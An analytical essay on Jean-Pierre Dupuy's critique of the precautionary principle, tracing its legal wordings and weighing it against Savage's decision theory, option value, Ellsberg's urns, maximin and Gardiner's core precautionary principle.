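# Dupuy's critique of the precautionary principle as a response to catastrophic uncertainty

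## The precautionary principle and Dupuy's objections to it

The precautionary principle is the rule in environmental law and policy that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against a threat of grave or irreversible harm. Governments began to adopt it in the 1970s and 1980s, and it entered international, European and French law in the 1990s. People have since invoked it over genetically modified crops, mad cow disease, food additives and the climate.

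Most critics of the precautionary principle think it goes too far and stifles research and industry. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who has attacked it since 2001, thinks nearly the opposite. In *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, Dupuy (2013) grants that the principle responds to a real problem, since humanity now faces threats to its survival and needs a new kind of prudence. But he argues that precaution is the old kind, the management of risks by probabilities under another name, and that it fails in the very cases for which people wanted something new.

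### The legal wordings

The precautionary principle has no single text. Zaccaï (2002), in *De la prévention à la précaution, et réciproquement*, begins the principle's history with a German clean-air law of 1974 and the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight. Under the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, where pollution could have serious or irreversible effects, the authorities should reduce the risk before they have irrefutable proof. In 1987, ministers from the North Sea countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before scientists had formally established a causal link.

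The most frequently quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This rules out only one excuse for inaction. A state that does nothing because the remedy is too expensive, or because its voters dislike it, has not broken the rule. Principle 15 also does not specify how much states should do, except that they should apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

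France wrote the precautionary principle into statute on 2 February 1995, in a law named after the environment minister, Michel Barnier. Dupuy criticizes the wording of this law. In the English version given in *Living with uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), "the absence of certainties", given the scientific and technological knowledge of the day, must not delay "effective and proportionate preventive measures". These measures must aim to forestall "a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment" and do so "at an economically acceptable cost".

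Each of these phrases narrows the rule. In *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, Guillaume Sainteny (2020), who teaches at AgroParisTech and believes the principle has an undeservedly bad name, goes through them one by one. The principle applies when certainty is absent, and in his reading only the knowledge available at the time counts, so nobody may judge a decision made in 2000 by what scientists had found out by 2020. The measures must be proportionate, which he takes to mean in keeping with both the possible damage and the current knowledge about it. A faint suspicion of a large harm therefore justifies less than a strong suspicion of the same harm.

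The Barnier law also requires the damage to be grave *and* irreversible, whereas Principle 15 of Rio requires only one or the other. An oil spill from which a coast recovers after some years would satisfy Principle 15 but not the Barnier law, as would the permanent loss of something trivial. The law's final condition is an acceptable cost. Sainteny reads this as a ceiling that applies however terrible the damage, and as a French addition with no counterpart at Rio. The second claim is not quite right, because the English text of Principle 15 refers to "cost-effective" measures, though the French version Sainteny quotes has only "effective" ones. The two conditions still differ, since a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to a given end, which may be very expensive, while an acceptable cost limits how much can be spent. The law leaves open who sets that limit.

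Ten years later, France gave the principle constitutional status in Article 5 of the 2005 Environment Charter. The article keeps the references to grave and irreversible damage and to proportionate measures, drops the phrase about cost, and adds a requirement that the measures be provisional. It also applies only to public authorities, and requires them to assess the risk as well as act on it.

Dupuy (2003), in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé*, argues that the Barnier sentence combines two conflicting ways of thinking. Proportion, effectiveness and reasonable cost belong to the familiar world of economic calculation, while the stress on uncertainty and irreversible damage reflects an awareness that this world has changed. Dupuy asks how anyone could know, if the uncertainty is genuine, what would be proportionate to an unknown damage or what adequate prevention would cost.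 He also asks how anyone should choose between the health of the economy and preventing the catastrophe if the cost proved unacceptable. But he considers it cruel and too easy to mock the sentence this way, and he does not pursue these questions.

They have a partial answer. Sainteny treats proportion as something the authorities keep reassessing. The authorities act on what they suspect, pay for research, and tighten or relax the measures as results come in. This is a sensible way to deal with a food additive, which a ministry can ban for two years and then readmit. It helps much less when there is no clear evidence of the damage until it has happened.

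Dupuy (2009), in *The Critique of the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, begins by wrongly attributing the sentence about grave and irreversible damage to the Maastricht treaty, the founding treaty of the European Union. The sentence comes from France's Barnier law, as Dupuy had written in 2003 and again with Grinbaum in 2005. Zaccaï prints the two texts side by side, and the treaty's environment article merely lists precaution among the principles on which Community policy rests, alongside preventive action and the rule that the polluter pays. The French employers' federation, Medef, also observed that the treaty introduced the principle without defining it. This small error matters because the French wordings are the most restrictive in Sainteny's comparison. An objection to the phrase about acceptable cost, for example, applies first to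 a French statute and not necessarily to precaution in general.

### Prevention, precaution and two kinds of not knowing

Environmental law already had a principle of prevention when the precautionary principle was introduced, and the relation between the two is important to Dupuy's argument. The standard French account comes from *Le principe de précaution* (Kourilsky and Viney 2000), a report that the prime minister commissioned in 1999 from Philippe Kourilsky, an immunologist, and Geneviève Viney, a professor of civil law. They delivered it that November and published it as a book the next year.

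The report rests on a distinction between known and potential risks. In *Le principe de précaution*, a commentary for the French ministry of research, Encinas de Munagorri (2000) explains that a known risk (*risque avéré*) has already done damage, so people can take steps to prevent more. A potential risk (*risque potentiel*) is one that people think could do damage but are not certain about. Prevention is the response to known risks, and precaution is the response to potential ones. Kourilsky and Viney also describe a potential risk, where it is uncertain whether any danger exists at all, as the "risk of a risk".

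Sainteny gives a good example of how people confuse precaution with prevention. In January 2000 the organisers of the Paris–Dakar rally cancelled part of the race because of a terrorist threat along the route, and one of them explained on the radio that this was simply the precautionary principle: when in doubt, abstain. Sainteny objects that the threat had been identified, so cancelling was a matter of prevention or plain prudence, and that precaution does not mean abstaining. Kourilsky and Viney had proposed replacing the proverb with their own maxim: when in doubt, do everything you can to act for the best.

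The line between prevention and precaution is not very sharp, as readers of Kourilsky and Viney's report noticed. Encinas de Munagorri describes a continuum from the certainty of a foreseeable damage to the uncertainty of a hypothetical danger, and a case can move along it. The contamination of French blood supplies with HIV was at first only suspected, and became a known risk when the suspicion came true. Zaccaï adds the examples of asbestos and mad cow disease, and doubts that the certainty that marks such a change is ever as solid as it looks. Kourilsky and Viney themselves allowed that precaution could be understood as extending the methods of prevention to uncertain risks.

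The rest of their report makes those methods plain. Turpin (2000), in *Le principe de précaution*, a review for a French engineering journal, reprints the report's definition of the principle. Decision-makers must detect and evaluate the risk, reduce it to an acceptable level and if possible eliminate it, all at an economically and socially bearable cost, and they may revise the arrangements at any time. A checklist of ten questions follows, one of which is whether an economic analysis has prepared the decision. The recommendations include wider use of cost-benefit analysis. These passages support the suspicion that precaution, as the report defines it, is a form of cost-benefit calculation.

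Dupuy objects to the word "potential" in this distinction because it suggests a danger that already exists and only has to be triggered, whereas the report means a danger that somebody has conjectured. He prefers to speak of conjectured risks or, in the paper with Grinbaum, hypothetical ones. Encinas de Munagorri has the same doubt about the term.

Dupuy's other remark is more important. He holds that the distinction between known and potential risks is an old one from economics, the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the American economist Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes proposed independently in 1921. Under risk, in this sense, the probabilities are available, at least in principle, because one can observe how often the event occurs. An insurer with records of a hundred thousand houses has a fair idea how many will burn down next year, though not which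 ones. Under uncertainty there are no such frequencies, as when a new organism is released and there is no large record of earlier releases to count.

Equating the two distinctions is helpful, and Dupuy's case depends on it, but they do not match exactly. Kourilsky and Viney's distinction depends on whether a danger is established, and Knight's on whether its probability can be measured. The threat to the rally was real enough for Sainteny to classify it under prevention, yet nobody could have calculated the probability of an attack from past races. Encinas de Munagorri makes the general point that a known risk is not always known in all its dimensions and may call for both prevention and precaution. Knight's uncertainty can arise in cases of prevention as well as precaution, so even if economists can eliminate his distinction, they have not necessarily eliminated the lawyers' distinction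 too. Acting on a suspicion that may prove unfounded still differs from acting on an established danger of unknown size, if only because one can investigate whether the suspicion is true.

### Dupuy and the origin of the critique

Dupuy had close ties to the French administration of risk. Born in 1941, he trained at the École polytechnique, the elite engineering school in Paris, and belonged to the state corps of mining engineers. He held a research post at CNRS, the national research centre, and taught social and political philosophy at the École polytechnique and at Stanford. Until 1999 he directed CREA, a centre he had founded to study knowledge and cognition. At the time of the 2003 article, he sat on the ethics and precaution committee of the national institute for agricultural research.

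Dupuy's critique also began in government. According to a note in the 2004 paperback edition of his *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, he presented a first version on 1 March 2001, at the opening session of a seminar on risk that the government's planning commission organised with the environment ministry and the finance ministry's forecasting directorate. The audience included the people whose methods he was attacking. The book first appeared in 2002, with the subtitle "when the impossible is certain".

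Dupuy sets out the objections in a short French article of 2003. His 2005 paper with Alexei Grinbaum, a colleague at CREA, repeats much of it in English, applies it to climate change and adds a good deal about complex systems. A 2009 chapter opens with the same sentences. Dupuy's book *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), translated by M. B. DeBevoise and Mark Anspach, reached English readers two decades after he made the argument it contains. Michigan State University Press gives its publication date as 1 November 2022, though some references, including Childs's review, *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, give 2023.

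Dupuy draws on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology has extended the reach of human action so far that ethics must take the future as its main concern. Dupuy and Grinbaum also take from Jonas the claim that, when the stakes are this high, it is morally irresponsible to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and that people must instead focus on the worst case and make sure it never happens.

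Dupuy counts three objections to the precautionary principle. There are really four, because the first contains two claims that can stand or fall separately:

- Precaution collapses into calculation, since modern decision theory lets people put a subjective probability, a number for their own degree of belief, wherever an observed frequency is missing, and from then on treats a conjectured risk like any other.
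- The principle mistakes the kind of uncertainty involved, because it assumes a gap in knowledge that more research could close, while the uncertainty about the new threats lies in the structure of the situation.
- It misses the retrospective side of moral judgment, because the right verdict on a gamble of this size may depend on how the gamble turns out.
- It misidentifies what stops people from acting, which is that they cannot believe in the catastrophe even when they know it is coming.

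Dupuy calls the last of these the most important, and it leads to his alternative, enlightened doomsaying, which treats the catastrophe as fixed in the future so that people will act to prevent it. It is also in slight tension with his objection about uncertainty. In one part of the 2003 article, he describes the threats as uncertain in a way that no research can resolve; a few pages later, he writes that there is little or no uncertainty, and that it serves at most as an alibi. Both can be true if it is certain that some disaster lies ahead but uncertain which one and when. In that case, the argument depends heavily on how much the experts know.

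## Does precaution reduce to ordinary cost-benefit analysis?

Dupuy's first objection concerns the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Precaution needs this distinction if, as he believes, it is a response to uncertainty in Knight's sense. But he thinks economists abandoned the distinction after the American statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

### How an unknown probability turns into a known one

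Savage defined probability by a person's choices between bets, which doesn't require data on past frequencies. Suppose an official must decide whether to allow the release of a new organism, and nobody has released anything like it before. She is offered two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the organism spreads, and the second if someone draws a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls out of 100. If she prefers the urn, she thinks the organism has less than a 10% chance of spreading. Her probability is the share of red balls that would make her indifferent between the two bets.

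Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if she assigned a probability to every event and always picked the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. Dupuy and Grinbaum explain that these probabilities reflect the coherence of one person's choices, not any regularity in nature.

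Dupuy set out the next step most clearly in his 2003 article. When people don't know a probability, they assign a distribution of probabilities to it, and then combine the two layers by the ordinary rules. Say a project could cause a loss of 10,000. Some scientists put the probability of the loss at 1% and others at 0.01%, and the official finds the two camps equally credible. Half of 1% plus half of 0.01% is 0.505%, so her expected loss is 50.5. An official next door, dealing with a well-studied hazard that strikes in 0.505% of cases, also arrives at 50.5. Both should allow the project if it brings in more than that, and refuse it if it brings in less. (Strictly, Savage's official could skip the middle step. She has a probability for the loss itself and doesn't need a probability of a probability.)

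The "risk of a risk" has become a risk, and Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that a risk economist or an insurance theorist "cannot see any essential difference between prevention and precaution".

For a single decision, taken once and for all, a known accident probability of 0.505% is equivalent to an even chance that the probability is 1% or 0.01%. The two situations differ for an insurer that covers ten thousand such projects. If the probability is known to be 0.505% and the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 losses, and fewer than 30 or more than 70 would be a surprise. If the probability is either 1% or 0.01%, and the same for every project, the insurer will have to pay for about 100 losses or about one, and almost certainly not for 50. The average is the same in both situations, but the insurer needs different reserves. An actuary can work this out with subjective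 probabilities, so the difference is compatible with Savage's theory and disappears only when projects are considered one at a time.

### The claim about practice

Dupuy makes a second claim that is easy to confuse with the first. He and Grinbaum write that applications of the precautionary principle generally amount to "little more than a glorified version of cost-benefit analysis". This claim is about what ministries and agencies do. Savage's theorems cannot establish it, because officials may not know his work or may ignore it.

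Dupuy and Grinbaum don't back the claim with any cases. Kourilsky and Viney's recommendation that the authorities make wider use of cost-benefit analysis is some evidence for it. In *Les rêves de la raison*, a preface to a collection on precaution, Dupuy (2004) adds the example of a brochure on nanotechnology from the French research ministry. The ministry asked readers to weigh the risks against "immense" advantages, and trusted them to find that the advantages were far greater. Dupuy points out that nobody could do this weighing, so the ministry had assumed its conclusion. The criticism is fair, but the ministry was promoting a technology, which is hardly applying the precautionary principle.

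Dupuy makes a better complaint in the same preface, which is that a debate about risks leaves out some effects of new technologies. He argues that an effect counts as a risk only if people agree that it is a harm, it has some degree of likelihood, and there is a population whose satisfaction measures the damage. A new technology may also give a few firms control over the production of living things, or blur the line between organisms and artefacts. Such effects meet none of the three conditions, so the debate would omit them even if agencies applied the precautionary principle without doing any arithmetic.

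In his contribution to *Faire face à l'incertitude* (2010), an issue of the engineering journal *Annales des Mines*, Dupuy mocks the World Trade Organization and other bodies for reportedly refusing to apply the principle unless the risk is established. If they do refuse, precaution has collapsed into prevention, but not in the way he described earlier. An agency that waits for proof gives a conjectured hazard no weight, whereas Savage's official weights it by how credible she finds it, so she will sometimes act on a suspicion. To the extent that agencies behave as Dupuy says in 2010, they are not doing what he accused them of in 2003.

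At least one large policy fits neither description. Godard and Lagadec (2003), in *Crises et précaution*, report that the North Sea states, citing the precautionary principle, set out to reduce synthetic chemicals in the sea to near zero within twenty-five years, and to return naturally occurring substances to their natural levels. The states neither waited for proof that each substance was harmful nor weighed the damage from each extra tonne against the cost of removing it. Godard, the economist who wrote the half of the text on precaution, explains that supporters of such policies expect the knowledge needed for fine adjustments to arrive too late. Dupuy's "generally" allows for exceptions, but without a count of cases we can't tell how many there are.

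### What changes when people can learn

So far, the official facing divided scientists has had to approve or reject the project immediately. Now suppose the project brings in 60 if it starts today and cannot be undone once started. She can also wait for a study that will show which camp is right, but if the project starts later, it brings in only 50.

| | The probability is 1% or 0.01%, and a study will show which | The probability is known to be 0.505% |
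|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 60 − 50.5 = 9.5 | 60 − 50.5 = 9.5 |
| Wait | ½ × (50 − 1) + ½ × 0 = 24.5 | 50 − 50.5 = −0.5 |

If she waits and the study points to 1%, the expected loss is 100, so she drops the project and gains nothing. If it points to 0.01%, the expected loss is 1, so she goes ahead and gains 49. Waiting therefore gains her 24.5 on average, compared with 9.5 from going ahead now. The official next door should start today because he has nothing to learn by waiting. The delay would only shrink his benefit until the project was no longer worth doing.

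Both officials have the same probability, 0.505%, and the same expected loss, yet she alone should hold back, only because the science in her case is unsettled. This looks very much like precaution, and it breaks none of Savage's rules. She should wait even if the delay greatly reduces the benefit, as long as it stays above 20, a third of what the project would bring today.

In *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (2000), the French economist Nicolas Treich distinguishes prevention from precaution. He accepts Savage's view that an estimated probability of 1% is as good as a measured one, but reserves the word "uncertainty" for a risk that people expect to see differently later. Prevention then means managing a risk as it stands, while precaution means managing the wait for information. This answers Dupuy's claim that economists *cannot* see an essential difference between the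 two, since Treich had published his distinction before Dupuy gave his first talk on the subject.

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that even a society indifferent to risk should lean towards decisions it can still change, if some of its choices are irreversible and it expects to learn more. Both conditions are necessary. If the official could start the project today and cancel it without harm when the results came in, she would have no reason to wait.

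Treich's example is an investment such as a dam. It costs 500, brings in 200 at once, and later yields either 1,000 or nothing, with even odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth about 155, so a standard calculation recommends it. But waiting to see whether the dam will pay is worth about 227. Nobody is in danger in this example. The same reasoning helps companies decide when to invest in a factory, and Treich openly borrows it from investment theory.

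This partly supports Dupuy, because precaution can differ from prevention and still be a branch of cost-benefit analysis. Treich says one of his aims is to show that minor amendments to cost-benefit analysis are enough to capture what matters about the new risks. Calling this approach "glorified cost-benefit analysis" is dismissive but not inaccurate.

Treich adds that most of the techniques in use at the time lacked the amendments and treated risks as if nobody would ever learn more about them. His example is the ozone layer. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol only in 1987. He thinks a static calculation in 1974 would surely have come out against cutting emissions, because catastrophe seemed unlikely and the cuts were expensive. It would also have ignored that the damage was irreversible and that scientists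 might learn more. Treich doesn't work out what a proper calculation would have shown.

### When more uncertainty calls for more caution

Gollier and colleagues tested whether expecting to learn more should always make people more careful today, as option value suggests. In their model, people consume an amount c₁ of a possibly toxic good in the first period and c₂ in the second. They suffer any damage later, in proportion to their accumulated exposure, δc₁ + c₂, where δ is the fraction of c₁ that persists. Asbestos, low-level radiation and carbon dioxide all work roughly like this. Between the two periods, researchers may report on how toxic the good is. Suppose two societies start with the same beliefs, but only one expects a report. The question is which should consume less in the first period.

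Expecting a report has two opposing effects. The society that expects one can adjust its later consumption to the findings, so it will be better off on average, which is a reason to worry less and consume more today. But its future also becomes more variable because it depends on what the researchers find, and a prudent society responds by cutting its exposure early. "Prudence" here is the economists' term for the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier.

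Whether the cautious effect dominates depends on the curvature of v, the utility of later consumption. It does so only if prudence, P = −v‴/v″, is at least twice risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. In the standard case, where relative risk aversion is a constant γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c at consumption c, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. When γ = 1, the prospect of a report makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning hardly mattered in several well-known climate models, since many such models use γ = 1.

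Nobody knows γ precisely. The paper cites estimates from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the historical returns on shares. If γ is above 1, the prospect of research is a reason for *less* restraint now, which is the kind of excuse for postponement that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration was meant to rule out. Even the condition P ≥ 2A guarantees caution only for a special family of utility functions, or for risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes.

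Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution but does not guarantee it. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reduce the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ = 2, the effects of irreversibility and better information opposed each other, and whether consumption rose or fell depended on how informative the research was. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect" (2009)* likewise finds that only a restricted class of preferences makes people more cautious regardless of what information they expect. In a book chapter, Gollier and Treich themselves write that the case for keeping options open has "a weak economic basis" once these other effects are included.

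Godard also doubts the model because it assumes that scientific uncertainty will shrink with time. If it doesn't, the effect vanishes while the need for a policy remains. The model applies only if people are unusually prudent and the measure both sets resources aside and reduces the source of the danger. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions may do both, but most precautionary measures, such as destroying stocks or giving up a product, simply cost money now. The model's main weakness is the assumption that uncertainty will shrink. The objection that few measures qualify is a little harsh, because the model covers any harm that builds up with exposure, not only the greenhouse effect.

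### Ellsberg's urns

In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list aversion to ambiguity as another effect that could justify precaution. The classic evidence for this aversion is a thought experiment by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg, which Dupuy and Grinbaum use against Savage.

Two urns hold 14 balls each. Urn A has seven white balls and seven black. Urn B also has white and black balls, but the player isn't told how many of each. She chooses an urn, then a colour, and wins if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Under Savage's theory, she never has a reason to insist on urn A. If she suspects that urn B has more of one colour, she should choose B and bet on that colour. Otherwise, her probabilities for B are fifty-fifty, the same as for A, and she should be indifferent. Ellsberg thought many people would still prefer A, and the answers he got from a group of leading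 economists supported this.

Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people are averse to not knowing, and that this aversion is stronger than their tendency to calculate. They also describe choosing urn B as turning away from information, which is misleading because Savage's player would gladly look inside urn B if she were allowed to.

The urns show that people, including some who teach the theory, don't always choose as Savage's conditions require, but that doesn't mean they are right to choose differently. Defenders of Savage reply that the player can toss a coin to pick her colour. This gives her an even chance of winning with urn B, whatever is in it, so it is hard to see what she gains by insisting on A. But the reply works only because she can bet on either colour. A regulator who licenses a chemical can bet only on its being harmless. A dislike of unknown odds is therefore harder to dismiss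 as a mistake when the hazards are real.

Dupuy can use the preference for urn A against Savage only if that preference is reasonable. But if it is, people can rationally treat uncertainty differently from risk, and precaution can rest on that difference. Dupuy is not contradicting himself, since he reports Savage's victory in economics without welcoming it. But he has then refuted only the kind of precaution held by economists who follow Savage. Some other kinds let people give extra weight to ambiguity, and others, such as maximin, use no probabilities at all.

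### Proportion and plausibility

Godard's March 2002 talk contains the fullest defence of precaution as something more than calculation. He aimed it mainly at admirers of Hans Jonas, whose rule against any action that might end in apocalypse he considers unworkable, but it also serves as an answer to Dupuy. For Godard, proportion is the core of the principle. He argues that people keep asking whether to apply the principle when they mean whether to ban something, and a ban is only the most severe of many measures. The mildest is monitoring, and those in between are research, public information, authorisation before sale, incentives and restrictions, and temporary suspension.

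Godard says that four things should determine the choice:

- how serious the harm would be, as far as current knowledge allows anyone to say;
- the level of safety that the authorities have set themselves, which European texts describe as high;
- the cost of the measures, including the benefits that people would give up. The authorities might reasonably ban a substance where there is a workable substitute and allow it where there is none;
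- the scientific plausibility of the hypothesis that there is a risk at all.

He admits that the first three are familiar. They follow the spirit of cost-benefit analysis, and nobody needed a precautionary principle to state them. In his view, the new element is the relation between the state and private firms. Outside a few sectors such as medicines, firms used to decide for themselves whether a new product was worth its risks. Now the state may ask what the product is good for before deciding whether the public should bear the risk. This changes who weighs the risks against the benefits, but not how they do it.

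Godard considers plausibility the distinctive element of precaution. The principle applies between ignorance and established risk. It is no help when nobody has any idea what the harm might be, and French law accordingly exempts producers from liability for harms that no one could have detected when the product went on sale, except for products derived from the human body. Established risks, such as floods and car accidents, belong to prevention and insurance. Between these limits, hypotheses range from bare speculation to cases where theory and observation agree and only proof is missing. Godard (1998), in an article also titled *Le principe de précaution*, had already proposed a kind of Richter scale for these hypotheses, with a different degree of safeguard for each stage.

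Godard sides with Kourilsky and Viney and the European Commission in holding that, other things being equal, the more plausible a risk is, the more severe the measures against it should be. A society with limited means can't treat every risk as the gravest, so it has to rank them. Godard finds the opposite view in the media and in public demands during crises such as mad cow disease: the less scientists know, the tougher the authorities should be. He explains well how people arrive at this view. They consider only the possible harm and forget the benefits, so the best outcome they can see is no harm. The earlier they look, the more hypotheses nobody has yet refuted, and each additional hypothesis can only make the picture worse, so every new product looks like a potential catastrophe.

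Godard's rule is sensible, but it is roughly what the official with the two camps of scientists was already doing. She weighted each hypothesis by its credibility, multiplied by the harm, and compared the result with the benefits. His rule changes in the same direction as hers whenever the harm, the plausibility or the cost changes. But he doesn't ask for a number, and his plausibility describes the state of the science, which others can inspect, whereas hers is one person's degree of belief.

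The missing number matters when the more plausible hypothesis is the less grave one. Suppose one hypothesis has a credibility of one in a thousand and a loss of 10 million, while another has even odds and a loss of 10,000. The expected losses are 10,000 and 5,000, so Savage's official should be willing to spend twice as much to avert the less plausible one. Godard's rule doesn't apply here, because it holds only when other things are equal. If he lets the authorities multiply credibility by loss, they are doing cost-benefit analysis and Dupuy is right. Otherwise, he still has to answer the question Dupuy raised about the Barnier law in 2003, which was what coefficient determines whether a measure is proportionate.

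Even attempts to allow for harms that nobody has thought of use the same arithmetic. Savage's official needs a complete list of the ways things could turn out. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space (2026)* adds one state for everything missing from the list. The decision-maker chooses a weight for that state and assumes a minimum amount by which the safe option would do better there. She should prefer the safe option if the weight times that amount exceeds the riskier option's advantage in the listed states. This gives a precautionary rule for cases where Godard thought precaution could do nothing, but the rule still multiplies a weight by a harm, and it depends on the assumption that surprises will be bad.

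Dupuy's own later reasoning also relies on expected losses. In the 2010 article he writes that the "original sin" of the precautionary principle was to base the new prudence on what people know about a risk rather than on the enormity of the stakes. He then argues that extreme events deserve more attention because their probability, though low, is much higher than a bell curve would suggest, and he defines the weight of such an event as its size multiplied by its probability, which is its expected loss. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives enormous stakes great weight, so their size alone can't show that people need a different method.

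Dupuy needs a reason why the amendments that Treich and others made to cost-benefit analysis would fail for catastrophes, and the example of the official's study suggests where to look for one. Waiting was worth 24.5 because the study was certain to be right. If the study is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 14.6. At about 70%, waiting is worth no more than going ahead at once. A study no better than a coin toss is worth nothing, and the same is true if the only way to find out is to suffer the loss. In that case the official with the divided scientists should do what her neighbour does, and the difference between precaution and prevention disappears, as Dupuy said it would. His first objection is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody can investigate before they occur.

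## Precautionary rules that do not use probabilities

Dupuy's first objection applies to anyone who weighs harms by their probability. Several philosophers have proposed precautionary rules that don't weigh harms this way, or that use probabilities in a way Savage's decision theory does not allow. If one of these rules works, precaution doesn't have to be a form of cost-benefit analysis.

### Maximin and the trouble with mere possibility

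The maximin rule ranks options by their worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 1997 that it could serve as a formal version of the precautionary principle. Suppose a government must either let a new technology proceed or restrict it, and nobody knows whether the technology is harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
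| Proceed | −1,000 | +10 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Maximin recommends restricting, because the worst outcome of restricting (−2) is better than the worst outcome of proceeding (−1,000). A cost-benefit analyst would first ask for the probability p that the technology is harmful. Proceeding has an expected value of 10 − 1,010p, which is better than −2 as long as p is below about 1.2%. She would therefore proceed at 1% and restrict at 2%, whereas maximin recommends restricting even if p is one in a billion.

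Dupuy's criticism does not apply to the maximin rule. An economist can always assign a subjective probability to the harm, but maximin does not use probabilities. People who apply the rule need to know only how the outcomes rank, not how bad they are.

Maximin can lead to poor choices because it ignores probabilities and every outcome except the worst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 in the better scenario and 6 in the worse, and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This would be absurd if the better scenario had a probability of 99%.

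A worse problem appears when restricting the technology could also lead to disaster. Suppose there is a third possibility, that the technology will turn out to be the only defence against some future epidemic.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Needed later | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | +10 | +10 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | −2 | −2 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst outcomes are now equal, so maximin ranks the two options equally, even if the third state is a thousand times less likely than the first. If the government breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, it should proceed, since +10 is better than −2. Anyone who opposes a restriction can therefore defeat it by suggesting one more possible disaster, however unlikely.

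In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson objected that the mere possibility of catastrophe supports opposite actions equally well. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) explains that Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a required state of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. He used the name "catastrophe principle" for the version in which the damage is a catastrophe and it is enough to know that it might happen. He compared this version to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, it is always possible that a precaution will itself cause a catastrophe.

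### Gardiner's core principle

The obvious remedy is to ignore far-fetched possibilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which borrows from John Rawls's account of when maximin is reasonable. Gardiner would apply maximin only under four conditions:

- the decision-makers have no knowledge of the probabilities, or only very unreliable knowledge;
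- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are in some adequate sense "realistic".

The first table fits these conditions well if nobody can estimate p and an outcome of −1,000 is realistic. The government would give up at most 12 and could avoid an outcome it finds intolerable. The example of 15 and 5 fails the third condition, because 5 is an acceptable outcome when the alternative may yield 6. Gardiner's own everyday example is buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle matches people's intuitions even in the standard environmental cases, and proposes a few practices from navigation that together match them better.

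The second condition needs a defence, since people usually care about gains. Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher, defends maximin for climate change on grounds of justice. She compares an outcome in which people spend money on unnecessary precautions that they could have used better with one she calls "Methane Nightmare", in which they take no precautions and later generations can barely survive. She argues that justice requires making the worst-off as well off as possible before considering total benefits, and that this duty extends to future people. Her argument requires the nightmare to be scientifically plausible, but does not require a probability for it. However, it will persuade only those who give the worst-off this absolute priority.

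Gardiner's fourth condition excludes the imaginary epidemic, but it may also make the rule depend on probability again. If "realistic" means "likely enough", the government needs a threshold, say one in a million. Above that threshold, it would treat a catastrophe with a probability of one in ten just like one with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, whereas in cost-benefit analysis every change in the probability changes the expected loss. The threshold is also odd because just above it the government would give up a nearly certain gain of 12 to avoid an expected loss of 0.001, while just below it the government would ignore the catastrophe.

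David Resnik, another philosopher who defends a version of the principle, distinguishes plausibility from probability. For him, a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as its coherence with other knowledge or its similarity to past cases. People may accept a threat as plausible and still think it almost impossible. This avoids using probabilities, but it makes governments guard against things they are nearly sure won't happen. Gardiner's condition seems to need at least a rough judgment of likelihood, because its purpose is to exclude remote possibilities.

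A rough judgment of probability falls short of the exact probability in Savage's theory, however. An engineer may be confident that an accident is more likely than one in a million, with no idea whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. She can meet both Gardiner's first and fourth conditions. A follower of Savage would reply that her choices between bets, if they were consistent, would reveal an exact number, so the first condition never holds. Gardiner therefore has to reject Savage's consistency conditions, and people's preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment gives him some reason to do so.

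The philosopher Greg Bognar revived Dupuy's charge against Gardiner in 2011, arguing that whenever Gardiner's principle applies, treating all the possible states as equally probable and maximising expected utility gives the same answer. In the first table, proceeding would then be worth −495, so the government should restrict the technology. But the answer depends on how finely people divide the states. If they distinguish 99 harmless states and one harmful state, proceeding is worth −0.1 and the government should go ahead. Maximin gives the same answer however they divide the states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Hansson's complaint that assigning equal probabilities treats ignorance as if it were a game of chance with known odds.

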